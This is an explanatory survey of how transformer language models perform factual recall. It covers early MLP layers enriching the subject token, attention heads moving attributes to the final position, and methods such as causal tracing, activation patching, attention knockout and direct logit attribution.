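# Parallel and additive mechanisms for factual recall in language models

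## Factual recall and the parts of a language model that perform it

A language model, which is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, performs factual recall when it completes a prompt with a fact that the prompt does not state. For example, it normally continues "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy". Because the prompt does not contain the answer, the association has to come from the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, which stay fixed from one prompt to the next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how a network's internal computations produce its output, use this small task as a test case for how language models store and use knowledge. They want to know which parts of the model produce "Italy", and why the model often still gives the answer when an experimenter disables one of them.

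A fact has a subject (the Colosseum), a relation (is in the country of) and an attribute (Italy). In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) gave Pythia-2.8b, a small open model, the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Of the candidate answers they checked, Italy ranked first, Albania second and Rome third. Albania is a country with no connection to the Colosseum, while Rome is closely connected to it but isn't a country. It looks as if one influence inside the model raises the scores of countries, another raises the scores of things associated with the Colosseum, and Italy ranks first because it benefits from both. The ranking alone can't establish this, so one has to look at the model's components.

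### From prompt to prediction

The models discussed here are transformers, as are nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, the name "Pietro Mennea" becomes the four tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea" (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Geva and colleagues studied the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers.

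Each layer contains a set of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. Only the heads move information from one token to another. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed that a head's work divides into two separable parts. The first is the attention pattern, which determines where the head takes information from. For each token, the head computes a set of weights over that token and the tokens before it, and the weights add up to one. The second part is a matrix that determines which features of the source vector the head copies and in what form it writes them at the destination. In the Colosseum prompt, a head acting at the word "of" might put most of its weight on the end of "Colosseum" and copy the features there that favour "Italy". The heads in a layer run in parallel, and their outputs are added together.

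Attention lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. When the model processes the last token of "Colosseum", it has no access to the later words "country of", so what the layers add there cannot depend on which fact the prompt requests. The model makes its prediction at the final token, "of", so attention heads must carry any information gathered about the Colosseum to that position.

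An MLP layer works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a longer list of numbers (the neurons, typically four times as many as the vector has entries), applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, describes an idealised case in which an attention head brings the information "Michael" to the token "Jordan", the first matrix responds to the pair, and the second matrix adds features such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player". In this case the name only triggers the recall, and the fact is stored in the weights of the second matrix. Beckmann also points out that any such matrix multiplication can be described either as retrieving stored features or as combining incoming ones, since the two descriptions are mathematically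 equivalent. Saying that the MLP layer looks up the fact is therefore often a good interpretation of the arithmetic, but not the only possible one.

### The residual stream as a sum

Heads and MLP layers do not replace a token's vector. They add to it. The running total at each token is the residual stream, and McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write its update at layer l as

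z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the stream after layer l, a(l) is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP layer. Applying the equation from the first layer to the last, layer L, gives

z(L) = z(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(L) + m(L)

where z(0) is the vector with which the token started.

To make a prediction, the model normalises this total at the final position and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one direction for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by their sum. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit for "Italy" is 2 higher than the logit for "Albania", "Italy" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the other logits are,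 and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit before they measure any component's effect.

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. Ignoring normalisation, the logit of "Italy" is therefore the sum of one number from each attention head, one from each MLP layer and one from the starting vector. Some of these numbers are positive and some are negative.

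Layer normalisation is the exception. Just before the unembedding, the model subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies learned scaling factors. Elhage and colleagues observe that everything except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant. The divisor depends on the whole vector, and therefore on every component. McGrath and colleagues, whose model uses a simpler normalisation that skips the subtraction, hold the divisor at the value it took in the run under study. With the divisor fixed, the logits are exactly linear in the component outputs. The divisor has to come from the full run, because scaling each output by its own size would give numbers that don't add up to the logit.

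This sum is exact for a run that has already happened, but it does not predict what the model would do with a component missing. The undated note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that every later layer computes its output from the stream through nonlinear functions, so adding a vector in the middle of the network also changes the later terms of the sum. The note adds that a network without any residual stream is "linear" in its layers' outputs in the same weak sense, with a weight of one on the last layer and zero on the rest. The objection seems correct. The architecture makes the contributions sum in any transformer on any prompt, so the fact that they sum gives no reason to think that the components work independently.

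### Reading contributions off the sum

The logit lens, which dates from 2020, uses the sum in the residual stream without changing the model's computation. It applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly to the stream after an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. Repeating this at each layer shows "Italy" rising in the ranking of predicted tokens.

The logit lens is more reliable on some models than on others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, confirmed that it works reasonably well on GPT-2 but found that it failed to extract plausible predictions from several other model families. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top candidate was often just the input token for more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its output was systematically skewed towards some words, by 4 to 5 bits in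 most layers, whereas the same measure between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was 0.0068 bits. Their tuned lens trains a small correction for each layer so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final one as closely as possible. Finding a word in a middle layer with the logit lens is decent evidence that the residual stream holds something related to it, but not finding one is only weak evidence that the stream doesn't.

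Direct logit attribution applies the same projection to a single component. Dividing one head's output at the final position by the fixed divisor, then multiplying by the unembedding direction for "Italy", gives the amount by which that head directly raised or lowered the logit of "Italy". The method remains standard. For example, *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) uses the same decomposition but sets aside layer normalisation in the derivation. Chughtai and colleagues refined the method by splitting a head's contribution according to the token it came from.

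Attribution of this kind is biased towards late components because it credits the last one to write a contribution, which may have originated much earlier. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) notes this limitation in its study of a task where models infer a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. There, a band of heads in the last six layers wrote the answer after other components had collected the information for it. The direct effect was also spread across many heads. In a Qwen model, it took 14 heads to account for half of the effect and 46 to account for 80%, while in SmolLM3 it took 8 and 45.

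### Changing the computation

Researchers intervene on a model to find out what its answer depends on. Ablation removes a component's output, either by setting it to zero or by substituting a value that carries no information about the prompt. Setting it to zero is crude, because the network may rely on the component's average output as a kind of constant. *reward-lens* (2026), which documents a software library for such experiments, notes that zero ablation puts the model into states that don't occur in normal use. McGrath and colleagues instead replaced a layer's output with its output on other prompts, using fifteen for each test, and averaged the results, which varied a lot between substitutes.

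Knocking out components one at a time can make each look unimportant when their functions overlap. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Knocking out the first MLP layer reversed the model's preference between the two names, while knocking out any other single MLP layer did little. But knocking out all the other MLP layers together reversed the preference about as strongly as knocking out the first.

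Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run of a model with the matching activation from another. Usually one run is clean, such as a run on the Colosseum prompt, and the other is corrupted, using a prompt with a scrambled subject. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") shows which ones are sufficient to restore "Italy", while copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") shows which ones are necessary to keep it.

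These two tests can give different results, and the case where they do is the one that matters for factual recall. Suppose that two pathways can each produce "Italy" without the other. Restoring either one in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so both look sufficient. Corrupting either one in the clean run changes little, because the other still works, so neither looks necessary. If the answer needed both pathways, corrupting one would destroy the answer and restoring one would not recover it. An experimenter who runs only one of the two tests can't tell which arrangement the model has.

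Attention knockout cuts a connection but leaves the components at both ends intact. Geva and colleagues introduced it to study factual recall. In every head across a window of consecutive layers (nine in GPT-2, five in GPT-J), they set the attention score between two chosen positions to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. If blocking attention from the final position to the subject sharply lowers the probability of the correct answer, information needed for the answer was moving from the subject to the final position at those layers. Unlike denoising, which shows where information is present, knockout shows where it travels. It blocks only the direct path, so information about the Colosseum that had already moved onto the relation tokens would still get through.

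### Direct and indirect effects

Ablation and attribution often disagree about the same component, and McGrath and colleagues use definitions from causal inference to explain why. A component's direct effect is how much the logit changes when that component's output changes and every other component keeps its value from the original run. Its total effect is how much the logit changes when all later components can respond to the same change. Its indirect effect is the part that passes through those later components. Direct logit attribution approximately measures the direct effect, while ablation measures the total effect.

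A component's direct effect on the prediction can differ greatly from how much the prediction depends on it overall. A component can have a direct effect only if it writes to the residual stream at the final position. An MLP layer acting on the Colosseum token has no direct effect, even if the answer depends heavily on it, because an attention head must first move its output to the final position. Attribution would therefore assign that layer no contribution to "Italy".

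McGrath and colleagues compared ablation with attribution, layer by layer, in a 7-billion-parameter model of DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. For most prompts and layers, ablation did less damage than attribution indicated, and the two measures barely correlated except in late layers. Ablation would be expected to do at least as much damage as attribution indicates, because removing a component destroys its direct contribution and may also break later components that use its output. Instead, later layers changed in a way that offset the loss, a phenomenon known as self-repair. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), an analysis of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, found a milder mismatch. Among the 45 components with the largest direct effects (32 heads and 13 MLP layers), the total effect followed the direct effect "only somewhat", and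 the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

So the question "how much does this attention head matter for the answer?" has at least two correct answers, and a claim about factual recall is hard to assess unless we know which one the experiment measured.

### From one location to several pathways

Early accounts of factual recall held that a model stores facts in its middle MLP layers and looks them up there. Geva and colleagues cite 2022 work by Meng and colleagues as an example of this focus on middle MLP layers, which rested on causal tracing, a form of denoising. Geva and colleagues' own experiments on GPT-2 and GPT-J gave a larger role to earlier MLP layers and to attention heads. In their account, the model first builds up information about the subject, then passes the relation to the final position, and finally extracts the attribute.

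Chughtai and colleagues studied that last stage more closely in Pythia-2.8b and found several mechanisms at the final position, some driven by the subject and some by the relation. Each raised the logit of the correct answer, but most could not have produced it alone. Their hand-made dataset was small, with 106 prompts covering ten relations, but *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the current view as one in which several mechanisms combine additively.

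More recent work has found multiple mechanisms earlier in the process too. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers through which a subject's representation must pass for the model to recall a given attribute. These minimal paths often skipped layers, and a single fact could have several paths of different lengths in different regions of the network. For example, two separate paths each let the model recall the same attribute of "Angela Merkel".

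## How early MLP layers load facts onto the subject

When a model completes "The Colosseum is in the country of", much of the recall happens at the last token of "Colosseum", several words before the end of the prompt. In this process, called subject enrichment, early layers add many attributes of the subject to its last token. Attention heads in the first few layers copy the earlier pieces of the name to that token, so that a single vector represents the whole name. MLP layers then add vectors for things associated with the full name. Because the subject comes before the relation in this prompt, the layers add the same attributes whichever relation follows.

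Geva and colleagues illustrate this process in GPT-2 with the Canadian ice hockey player Mark Messier. They projected the representation of the last token of his name onto the vocabulary at several depths. At layer 25 of 48, the top words included "Jr", "era" and "Architects". By layer 35, they were mostly about hockey, including "NHL", "Rangers", "Canucks" and "Oilers".

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gave the first strong evidence that the last subject token matters. It used causal tracing, a form of denoising. For example, the model normally completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng and colleagues corrupt this input by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and the model usually loses the answer. They then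 repeat the corrupted run with one activation, at one token and one layer, restored to its value from the original run.

Write P for the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run, P* for its probability in the corrupted run, and P*(h) for its probability when the experimenters restore activation h. Then

total effect = P − P*

indirect effect of h = P*(h) − P*

The second quantity measures how much of the lost answer one activation can restore. It differs from the indirect effect that McGrath and colleagues defined, so "restoration effect" is a clearer name here.

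Across 1,000 factual statements in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points, nearly half. Restoring it at the final token in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model predicts the answer from that position. At the subject, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

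Restoring a clean vector at the subject also gives the later MLP layers at that token a clean input, so the effect may depend on what those layers compute. To test this, Meng and colleagues repeated the restoration with the MLP outputs at that token frozen at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. Freezing the attention outputs produced no such change. This suggests that the residual stream in low layers holds the subject's name but not yet the fact, and that the MLP layers in between use the name to produce the fact.

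Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers store facts and recall them at the subject's last token, and they conjectured that any of these layers could hold a given fact equally well. The experiment gives stronger evidence for the token position than for the layer. The residual stream after layer 15 contains everything that the layers up to 15 have written, so a peak there doesn't show that layer 15 or its neighbours wrote the fact.

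Later studies have repeated the tracing on other models, with mixed results about the roles of MLP and attention layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found the effects in early MLP layers in GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, but in early attention layers in models based on Qwen. It also tested single-token subjects, which don't require the model to combine information from several name tokens. GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model still relied on early MLP layers, but in every model the token just after the subject became more important. The paper attributes this to single-token subjects giving the model too few positions to accumulate knowledge, so some of the recall moves to the next token.

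Such comparisons can understate the role of MLP layers when they restore only one component at a time. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. When it restored components individually, only the first layer's attention stood out, with an effect of about 0.23, and no single MLP layer exceeded about 0.03. Restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together gave 0.781, and adding the first layer's attention raised this to 0.943. Together, the MLP layers accounted for most of the effect, but what they retrieved probably depended on what attention had already written at the subject. Something similar might explain the Qwen result, but testing this would require joint restorations on those models.

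### The attributes rate

Causal tracing locates an important vector but doesn't show what information it contains. Geva and colleagues examined the contents of such vectors, using 1,209 queries that the same GPT-2 answered correctly and 1,199 that the larger GPT-J answered correctly.

To compute their measure, the attributes rate, they projected the residual stream at the last subject token onto the vocabulary, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the share that appeared in a list of words related to the subject. To build each list, they retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a standard search algorithm and kept those that contained the subject's name in the text or in a title, an average of 58.1 paragraphs per subject for GPT-2 and 54.3 for GPT-J. They split these paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and anything shorter than three characters, which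 left about 1,154 tokens per subject for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J.

In both models, the rate at the last subject token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. In the middle and upper layers, it was well above the rates at the subject's first token, the token after the subject and the final position. The list covers about 2% of the vocabulary of some 50,000 tokens, so 50 tokens drawn at random would have a rate of about 2%.

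Some of this information is there from the start, because the embedding of a token like "iPod" already points towards related words. The embedding of the best-scoring token in each name reached an average rate of 19.3 in GPT-2 and 28.6 in GPT-J, while the average of a name's embeddings reached only 4.1 and 11.5. The layers therefore add a good deal. To find which parts of them add it, Geva and colleagues set the output of ten consecutive MLP layers to zero at the last subject token, and in a separate run did the same to ten consecutive attention layers. Zeroing the early MLP layers in GPT-2 cut the rate at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. GPT-J, measured at layer 22, showed a similar pattern.

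Zero ablation is a crude test, but ablating attention this way did much less damage than ablating the MLP layers, so the difference is probably real. This result places attribute recall earlier, and across more layers, than Meng and colleagues did.

### Related words and usable attributes

A high attributes rate shows that the vector at the subject points towards words that occur near the subject's name in Wikipedia, which is weaker than showing that the vector holds facts about the subject. The words for Mark Messier at layer 35 included his former teams, the Rangers, Canucks and Oilers, but also "Islanders" and "Leafs", teams he never played for. Individual neurons seem to add even less specific information. For Mark Walters, an English footballer, the projection of a dominant neuron in layer 10 contained "midfielder" and "striker", but also "rebounds", "backfield" and "touchdowns". This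 neuron seems to add something like "team sports", which would count towards the rate without identifying which sport Walters played.

The rate can also miss the correct answer. Geva and colleagues took cases where attention layers at the final position had picked out the correct answer, and found that its average rank in the projection of the subject's vector was 999.5. A few very large ranks could inflate this average, but the rate counts only the top 50 tokens, so it must have missed the answer in a good share of cases. The vector may well carry the attribute in a direction that an attention head can extract but that projecting through the unembedding doesn't reveal.

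The attributes rate alone doesn't show whether the model uses what the MLP layers add, but another experiment gives better evidence. Geva and colleagues measured how often the attention output at the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token in at least one layer. They then repeated the measurement after giving later attention layers an older representation of the subject, taken from the embeddings or from layer 1, 5, 10 or 20. The attention layers extracted the answer up to 50% less often when given early representations of the subject. Replacing the representations of other tokens with older ones caused a smaller drop, which suggests that the effect isn't just the result of feeding a late layer an early-layer vector.

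This shows that attention heads depend on something that layers after the first few add to the subject's vector, but not that they depend on the particular words that appear in the projection. To show the latter, one would need to read the vector the way the heads do.

### From a name to a sport

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this process in a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*. They focused on one relation, the sport an athlete plays, in Pythia-2.8b. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the right sport more than 50% probability. Each prompt began with an example about a golfer.

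One attention head, numbered 20 in layer 16, carried much of the information about the sport from the last name token to the final position. Multiplying that head's output matrix by the unembedding directions for the three sports gives a fixed linear map from the vector at the last name token to three scores. The map needs no training data because it is built from the model's existing weights. When it replaced everything the model does from layer 16 on, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

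Applying the same map at earlier layers shows when the sport becomes readable. The map was right for about 90% of athletes by layer 6 and improved little after around layer 8. It worked almost as well when the model saw only a name, with no example before it and no question after it. This is the most direct evidence that the model looks up the sport without needing to see the relation first. However, the test covered only one relation, and the team may have included a few athletes whose sport the model had guessed by luck.

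The team then removed parts of the model to see what the lookup required. Attention from layer 2 onwards contributed little, but removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic. With no attention after layer 1 and the fixed map in place of the upper layers, the model still reached 85% accuracy using the MLP layers up to layer 6, and up to 94% with more MLP layers. In this simplified model, attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the pieces of the name, and MLP layers 2 to 6 convert the result into a vector from which the sport can be read.

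Attention may have had only a small effect in Geva and colleagues' knockout because a distinctive surname suggests a good deal by itself. Hockey words might remain in the vector for "Mark Messier" even if the model can no longer combine the two names, but the surname "Jordan" alone doesn't determine which sport a particular Jordan plays. The attributes rate may therefore understate how much recall depends on combining the parts of a name, although the two experiments used different models and different kinds of fact.

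### The search for single neurons

For athletes with two-token names, the input to the MLP layers is close to a plain sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. This makes the lookup a hard problem. For any linear function f on such sums,

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

A linear score that is high for both basketball players must also be high for at least one of the invented names. To distinguish the players from the invented names, the MLP layers have to use their nonlinear functions to respond to a combination of names rather than to each name separately.

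In a follow-up post, the Google DeepMind team tested two ideas of how early MLP layers load facts onto the subject. In the simpler one, individual neurons each recognise certain full names and write out everything the model has learned about those people. Layers 2 to 6 would then work in parallel, and the same neurons would matter for every fact about one person. Neither prediction held. Cutting the connections between MLP layers damaged performance, especially the connections from layer 2, so later layers build on earlier ones. The team also took nine facts that the model could recall about Michael Jordan and removed neurons one at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact mostly didn't matter for the others. The only moderate overlap was between the years of his NBA draft and his Olympic appearance.

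They also measured how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the two halves would predict. For the neurons that feed the sport to the layer-16 head, a median of about 23% of this excess came from the neuron's own nonlinear function. Most of it was already present in the neuron's input, so earlier layers had begun to combine the two halves.

The other idea was that the first of these MLP layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code, regardless of whose name it is, and later ones map the codes to sports. The strict version of this idea also failed. A classifier trained on each layer's output got steadily better at naming the sport from the start, whereas pure scrambling would have kept it at chance in the early layers. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than invented ones. A looser version may still hold, because the MLP outputs broke 60 to 70% of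 the additive structure in the names, on the team's measure, and the classifier improved noticeably between layers 4 and 5. The team considers this version plausible but very hard to falsify.

Nanda's team found one interpretable neuron, in layer 5, that was more active for baseball players than for other athletes. It separated the two groups with an AUC of 89.3% (the chance that it ranks a random baseball player above a random non-player). Replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron wasn't a pure baseball detector, since on Wikipedia text it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links". Nanda thought the team had mostly failed at its ambitious goal of explaining how the five layers work.

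More recent work gives single neurons a larger role, though it looks for something slightly different. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) searched a 28-layer model for "entity cells", neurons that respond consistently to one person or thing across many prompts. For 99.0% of the entities, the top-ranked neuron was in layers 0 to 5. In 131 of 200 cases, suppressing such a neuron impaired recall about its entity but left recall about other entities near normal. For example, suppressing one neuron in layer 2 disrupted recall of facts about Barack Obama.

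If this holds up, an entity cell would be an identity marker on which many facts depend, and the facts could still be spread over other neurons. That is hard to reconcile with the Michael Jordan result, where a shared marker should have shown up as a neuron that mattered for all nine facts. The results may differ because the models differ, or because the Google DeepMind team removed neurons only in layers 2 to 6, while some entity cells could be in earlier layers. The effect was also missing in 69 of the 200 candidates, so the method doesn't find a single point of control for every subject.

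### Models that recognise the subject too late

If the layers that recall attributes sit early in the network, a model that identifies its subject only halfway through its layers should recall less about it, even if the identification is correct. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested this on vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model known as the backbone. If a question includes the name "Perito Moreno Glacier", that name is available from the first layer, but the glacier's identity may take many layers to emerge from a photograph.

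One study compared how well 14 vision-language models answered factual questions about the subject of an image and the same questions when text named the subject. Each model was tested on 1,000 questions for which it had correctly identified what the image showed. Eleven of the 14 models did worse with the image. In five of the models, a fast, gradient-based approximation of activation patching identified the components on which correct answers depended. The text backbones all relied on early MLP and attention layers at the subject's tokens and on middle-to-late layers at the final position. Only some of the vision-language models also relied on the early layers.

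| Vision-language model | Accuracy with the name in text | Accuracy with the image | Early layers active at the image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% | No |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | No |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | Yes |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | Yes |

Linear classifiers trained to name the pictured object supported the same conclusion. They did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the three LLaVA models, but did well throughout in Qwen and Gemma. Qwen and Gemma also had far more training on images, which could have improved their recall for other reasons, so Venhoff and colleagues intervened on the computation. For each LLaVA model, they took 100 questions that it got wrong and its text backbone got right. They copied the backbone's early MLP outputs at the subject's name into the vision-language model as it processed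 the image. On average, this corrected 35% of the answers. Copying the same outputs to randomly chosen positions corrected 16%, and feeding the model's own later-layer activations back into its earlier layers corrected 13%.

This is good causal evidence that early MLP outputs carry something the LLaVA models lack, but the size of the effect should be discounted somewhat. An image has no tokens that correspond to the words of a name, so the experimenters had to choose where to insert the outputs. They used gradients to pick the position that would most push the model towards the backbone's answer, which was always correct on these questions. Some of the advantage over random positions could come from this choice. About two thirds of the errors remained, perhaps in part because training on images had altered the LLaVA models' own copies of the backbone.

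Prompting the models to reason step by step is another check, because once a model writes down what it sees, its early layers can process the name as text. This prompting raised Pixtral-12B's accuracy on images from 36% to 48%, while its text backbone gained only 4 points. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 28% to 37% on images, while its backbone gained one point. The smallest LLaVA model got slightly worse, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers.

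## Attention heads that read attributes from the subject

After the early layers enrich the last subject token with information about the Colosseum, attention heads carry that information to the final position. Researchers agree on this but disagree about how selective the heads are. A head might copy only the attribute needed to complete the prompt, or it might copy every attribute it can read, with other components favouring the right answer.

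### When subject and relation information arrive

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout at successive layers of GPT-2 and GPT-J to find where the final position receives information about the subject and the relation. In separate runs, they blocked its attention to the subject tokens and to all the other earlier tokens, which they counted as the relation. Blocking the subject tokens did the most damage in the middle-to-upper layers, where it reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the relation tokens reduced it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers. In a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", the final position therefore takes in information from "is in the country of" before information from "Colosseum". This order held whether the prompt named the subject before or after the relation.

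Most of the subject information that matters for the prediction comes from the last subject token. When experimenters let the final position attend to that token but to no other part of the name, GPT-2 usually made the same prediction. When the only name token it could attend to was an earlier one, the probability of that prediction typically fell by 50 to 100%.

The percentages need some correction because GPT-style models are disrupted when the final position can't attend to the first token of the prompt, whatever that token is, and in many prompts it belongs to the subject. When the first token was left unblocked, blocking the subject caused a drop of up to 40% instead of 60%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation tokens anywhere in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. Both peaks remained, still at different layers, so their timing is more reliable than the size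 of the drops.

Later knockout experiments support the earlier finding about the subject but are less clear about the order in which subject and relation information arrive. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) tested Mamba models, which carry information forward in a running state instead of using transformer attention, and found that cutting the final token off from the subject in late-intermediate layers also lowered the probability of the answer. *Paths Not Taken* (2025), which compared English prompts with prompts in other languages and defined the relation tokens more narrowly, found that subject and relation information both reached the final position in layers 10 to 20. One could still arrive slightly earlier within that range, but the two stages look less separate than in GPT-2.

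Information can flow strongly from the subject even when the model's answer is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured the size of the vector that attention carries from the subject to the final position in LLaMA-3-8B. In the middle layers, the vector was large both for correct answers and for wrong answers that drew on the model's knowledge of the subject. It was consistently smaller only for wrong answers unconnected to that knowledge.

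### Extraction events

Knockout shows that the model needs information from the subject, but not that attention carries the answer itself. To test this, Geva and colleagues counted "extraction events", in which an attention layer's output at the final position already has the model's eventual answer as its top token. At least one layer had such an event for 68.2% of queries in GPT-2 and 76.7% in GPT-J. On average, about two layers per query produced a match. MLP layers at the final position produced matches less often, for 31.3% of queries in GPT-2 and 41% in GPT-J.

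Attention does more here than copy a word that already dominates the subject's vector, where the answer's average rank was the 999.5 mentioned earlier.

Extraction depends on both the subject tokens and the rest of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject cut the share of GPT-2 queries with an extraction event from 68.2% to 30.2%, and blocking attention to the other tokens cut it to 31.5%. When the final position could attend only to itself and the last subject token, the share was 44.4%. Some events still occurred without any attention to the subject, so the subject tokens aren't the only source. Some information about the subject has probably already moved onto the relation tokens, and some answers may be easy to guess from the relation.

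A head's weight matrices define a fixed mapping from any input token to output tokens, which one can calculate without running the model. Geva and colleagues also checked whether this mapping placed the attribute among the top ten outputs for one of the subject's tokens. At least one head's mapping did so for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J. In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least a tenth of the queries, and these held hundreds of mappings, such as "Helsinki" to "Finnish" and "Korean" to "Seoul".

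Geva and colleagues conclude that attention heads store facts as well as move them. That seems right for some associations, but their examples include mappings such as "Sven" to "Swedish" and "stadt" to "Germany", which are guesses from the form of a name rather than facts about a particular person or place. The calculation also starts from raw token embeddings, while in a real run the heads read the enriched vector. In most events, where the calculation found no mapping, the heads may well depend on what the MLP layers have added.

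An extraction event is a property of a whole attention layer, whose output is the sum of many heads' outputs. "Italy" could have the highest score because one head read it from the subject, or because one head raised the scores of everything connected with the Colosseum while another raised the scores of countries. Distinguishing these cases requires examining individual heads and where each one gets its information.

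### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

Chughtai and colleagues did this in Pythia-2.8b with their 106 prompts, which ask about such things as the sport a person plays, the country a landmark is in and the main nutrient of a food. They kept a prompt only if the correct attribute was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens, and it was usually the highest. For each one they drew up two lists of candidates:

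- S contains attributes of the subject. For Kobe Bryant these include "basketball", "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA".
- R contains answers that fit the relation. For "plays the sport of" these include "basketball", "tennis", "golf" and "football".

The correct attribute is on both lists. GPT-4 proposed the candidates and the researchers filtered them by hand.

Many studies measure how strongly a component favours the right answer over one wrong answer of the same kind, such as Italy over France. This measure misses part of the computation. A component that raises the scores of all countries equally gets zero, although without it the model might answer "Rome". Comparing "Italy" with the rest of S and the rest of R shows what both the subject and the relation contribute.

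The new step in the method starts from the way a head builds its output. Let A(k) be the attention weight that a head gives to token k from the final position, x(k) the normalised residual stream vector at token k, and M the head's fixed matrix from input to output. Then

head output = Σ A(k) · x(k)M

where the sum runs over all tokens up to the final position. With u as the unembedding direction for "Italy" and σ as the fixed normalisation divisor, direct logit attribution gives

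contribution to "Italy" = Σ A(k) · (x(k)M · u) / σ

The contribution is again a sum with one term per source token, so it splits exactly into a part from the subject tokens, a part from the relation tokens and a small remainder from the word "Fact:" at the start of the prompt.

Chughtai and colleagues classify heads separately for each relation, after averaging the contributions from the subject tokens and from the relation tokens over all prompts for that relation. A head is a subject head if its average contribution from the subject tokens is more than ten times its average from the relation tokens, a relation head if the ratio is more than ten the other way, and a mixed head otherwise. For example, a head that adds an average of 1.0 to the logit of the right country through the subject tokens and 0.05 through the relation tokens has a ratio of 20, so it is a subject head. Among the ten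 heads with the largest direct contributions on each prompt, they classed 37% as subject heads, 33% as relation heads and 30% as mixed heads.

The cut-off of ten is a convention, and the researchers acknowledge that the boundary of the mixed class is fuzzy. Each label applies to a head for a particular relation, so a head can be a subject head for one relation and have a different label for another. The method also attributes information to the token the head read it from, even if the information originated elsewhere. For example, if an earlier layer has copied facts about the Colosseum onto the word "country", the method attributes them to the relation.

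### Subject heads and misfiring

Because a head's matrix M is fixed, one can compute what a subject head would write if it attended only to the last subject token. Chughtai and colleagues did this for seven heads and eight subjects and listed the highest-scoring tokens. Head 9 in layer 21 gave "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer, but no confident answer for Stephen Hawking. Head 20 in layer 16 also read sports, and the Google DeepMind team had earlier found that this head carries an athlete's sport to the final position.

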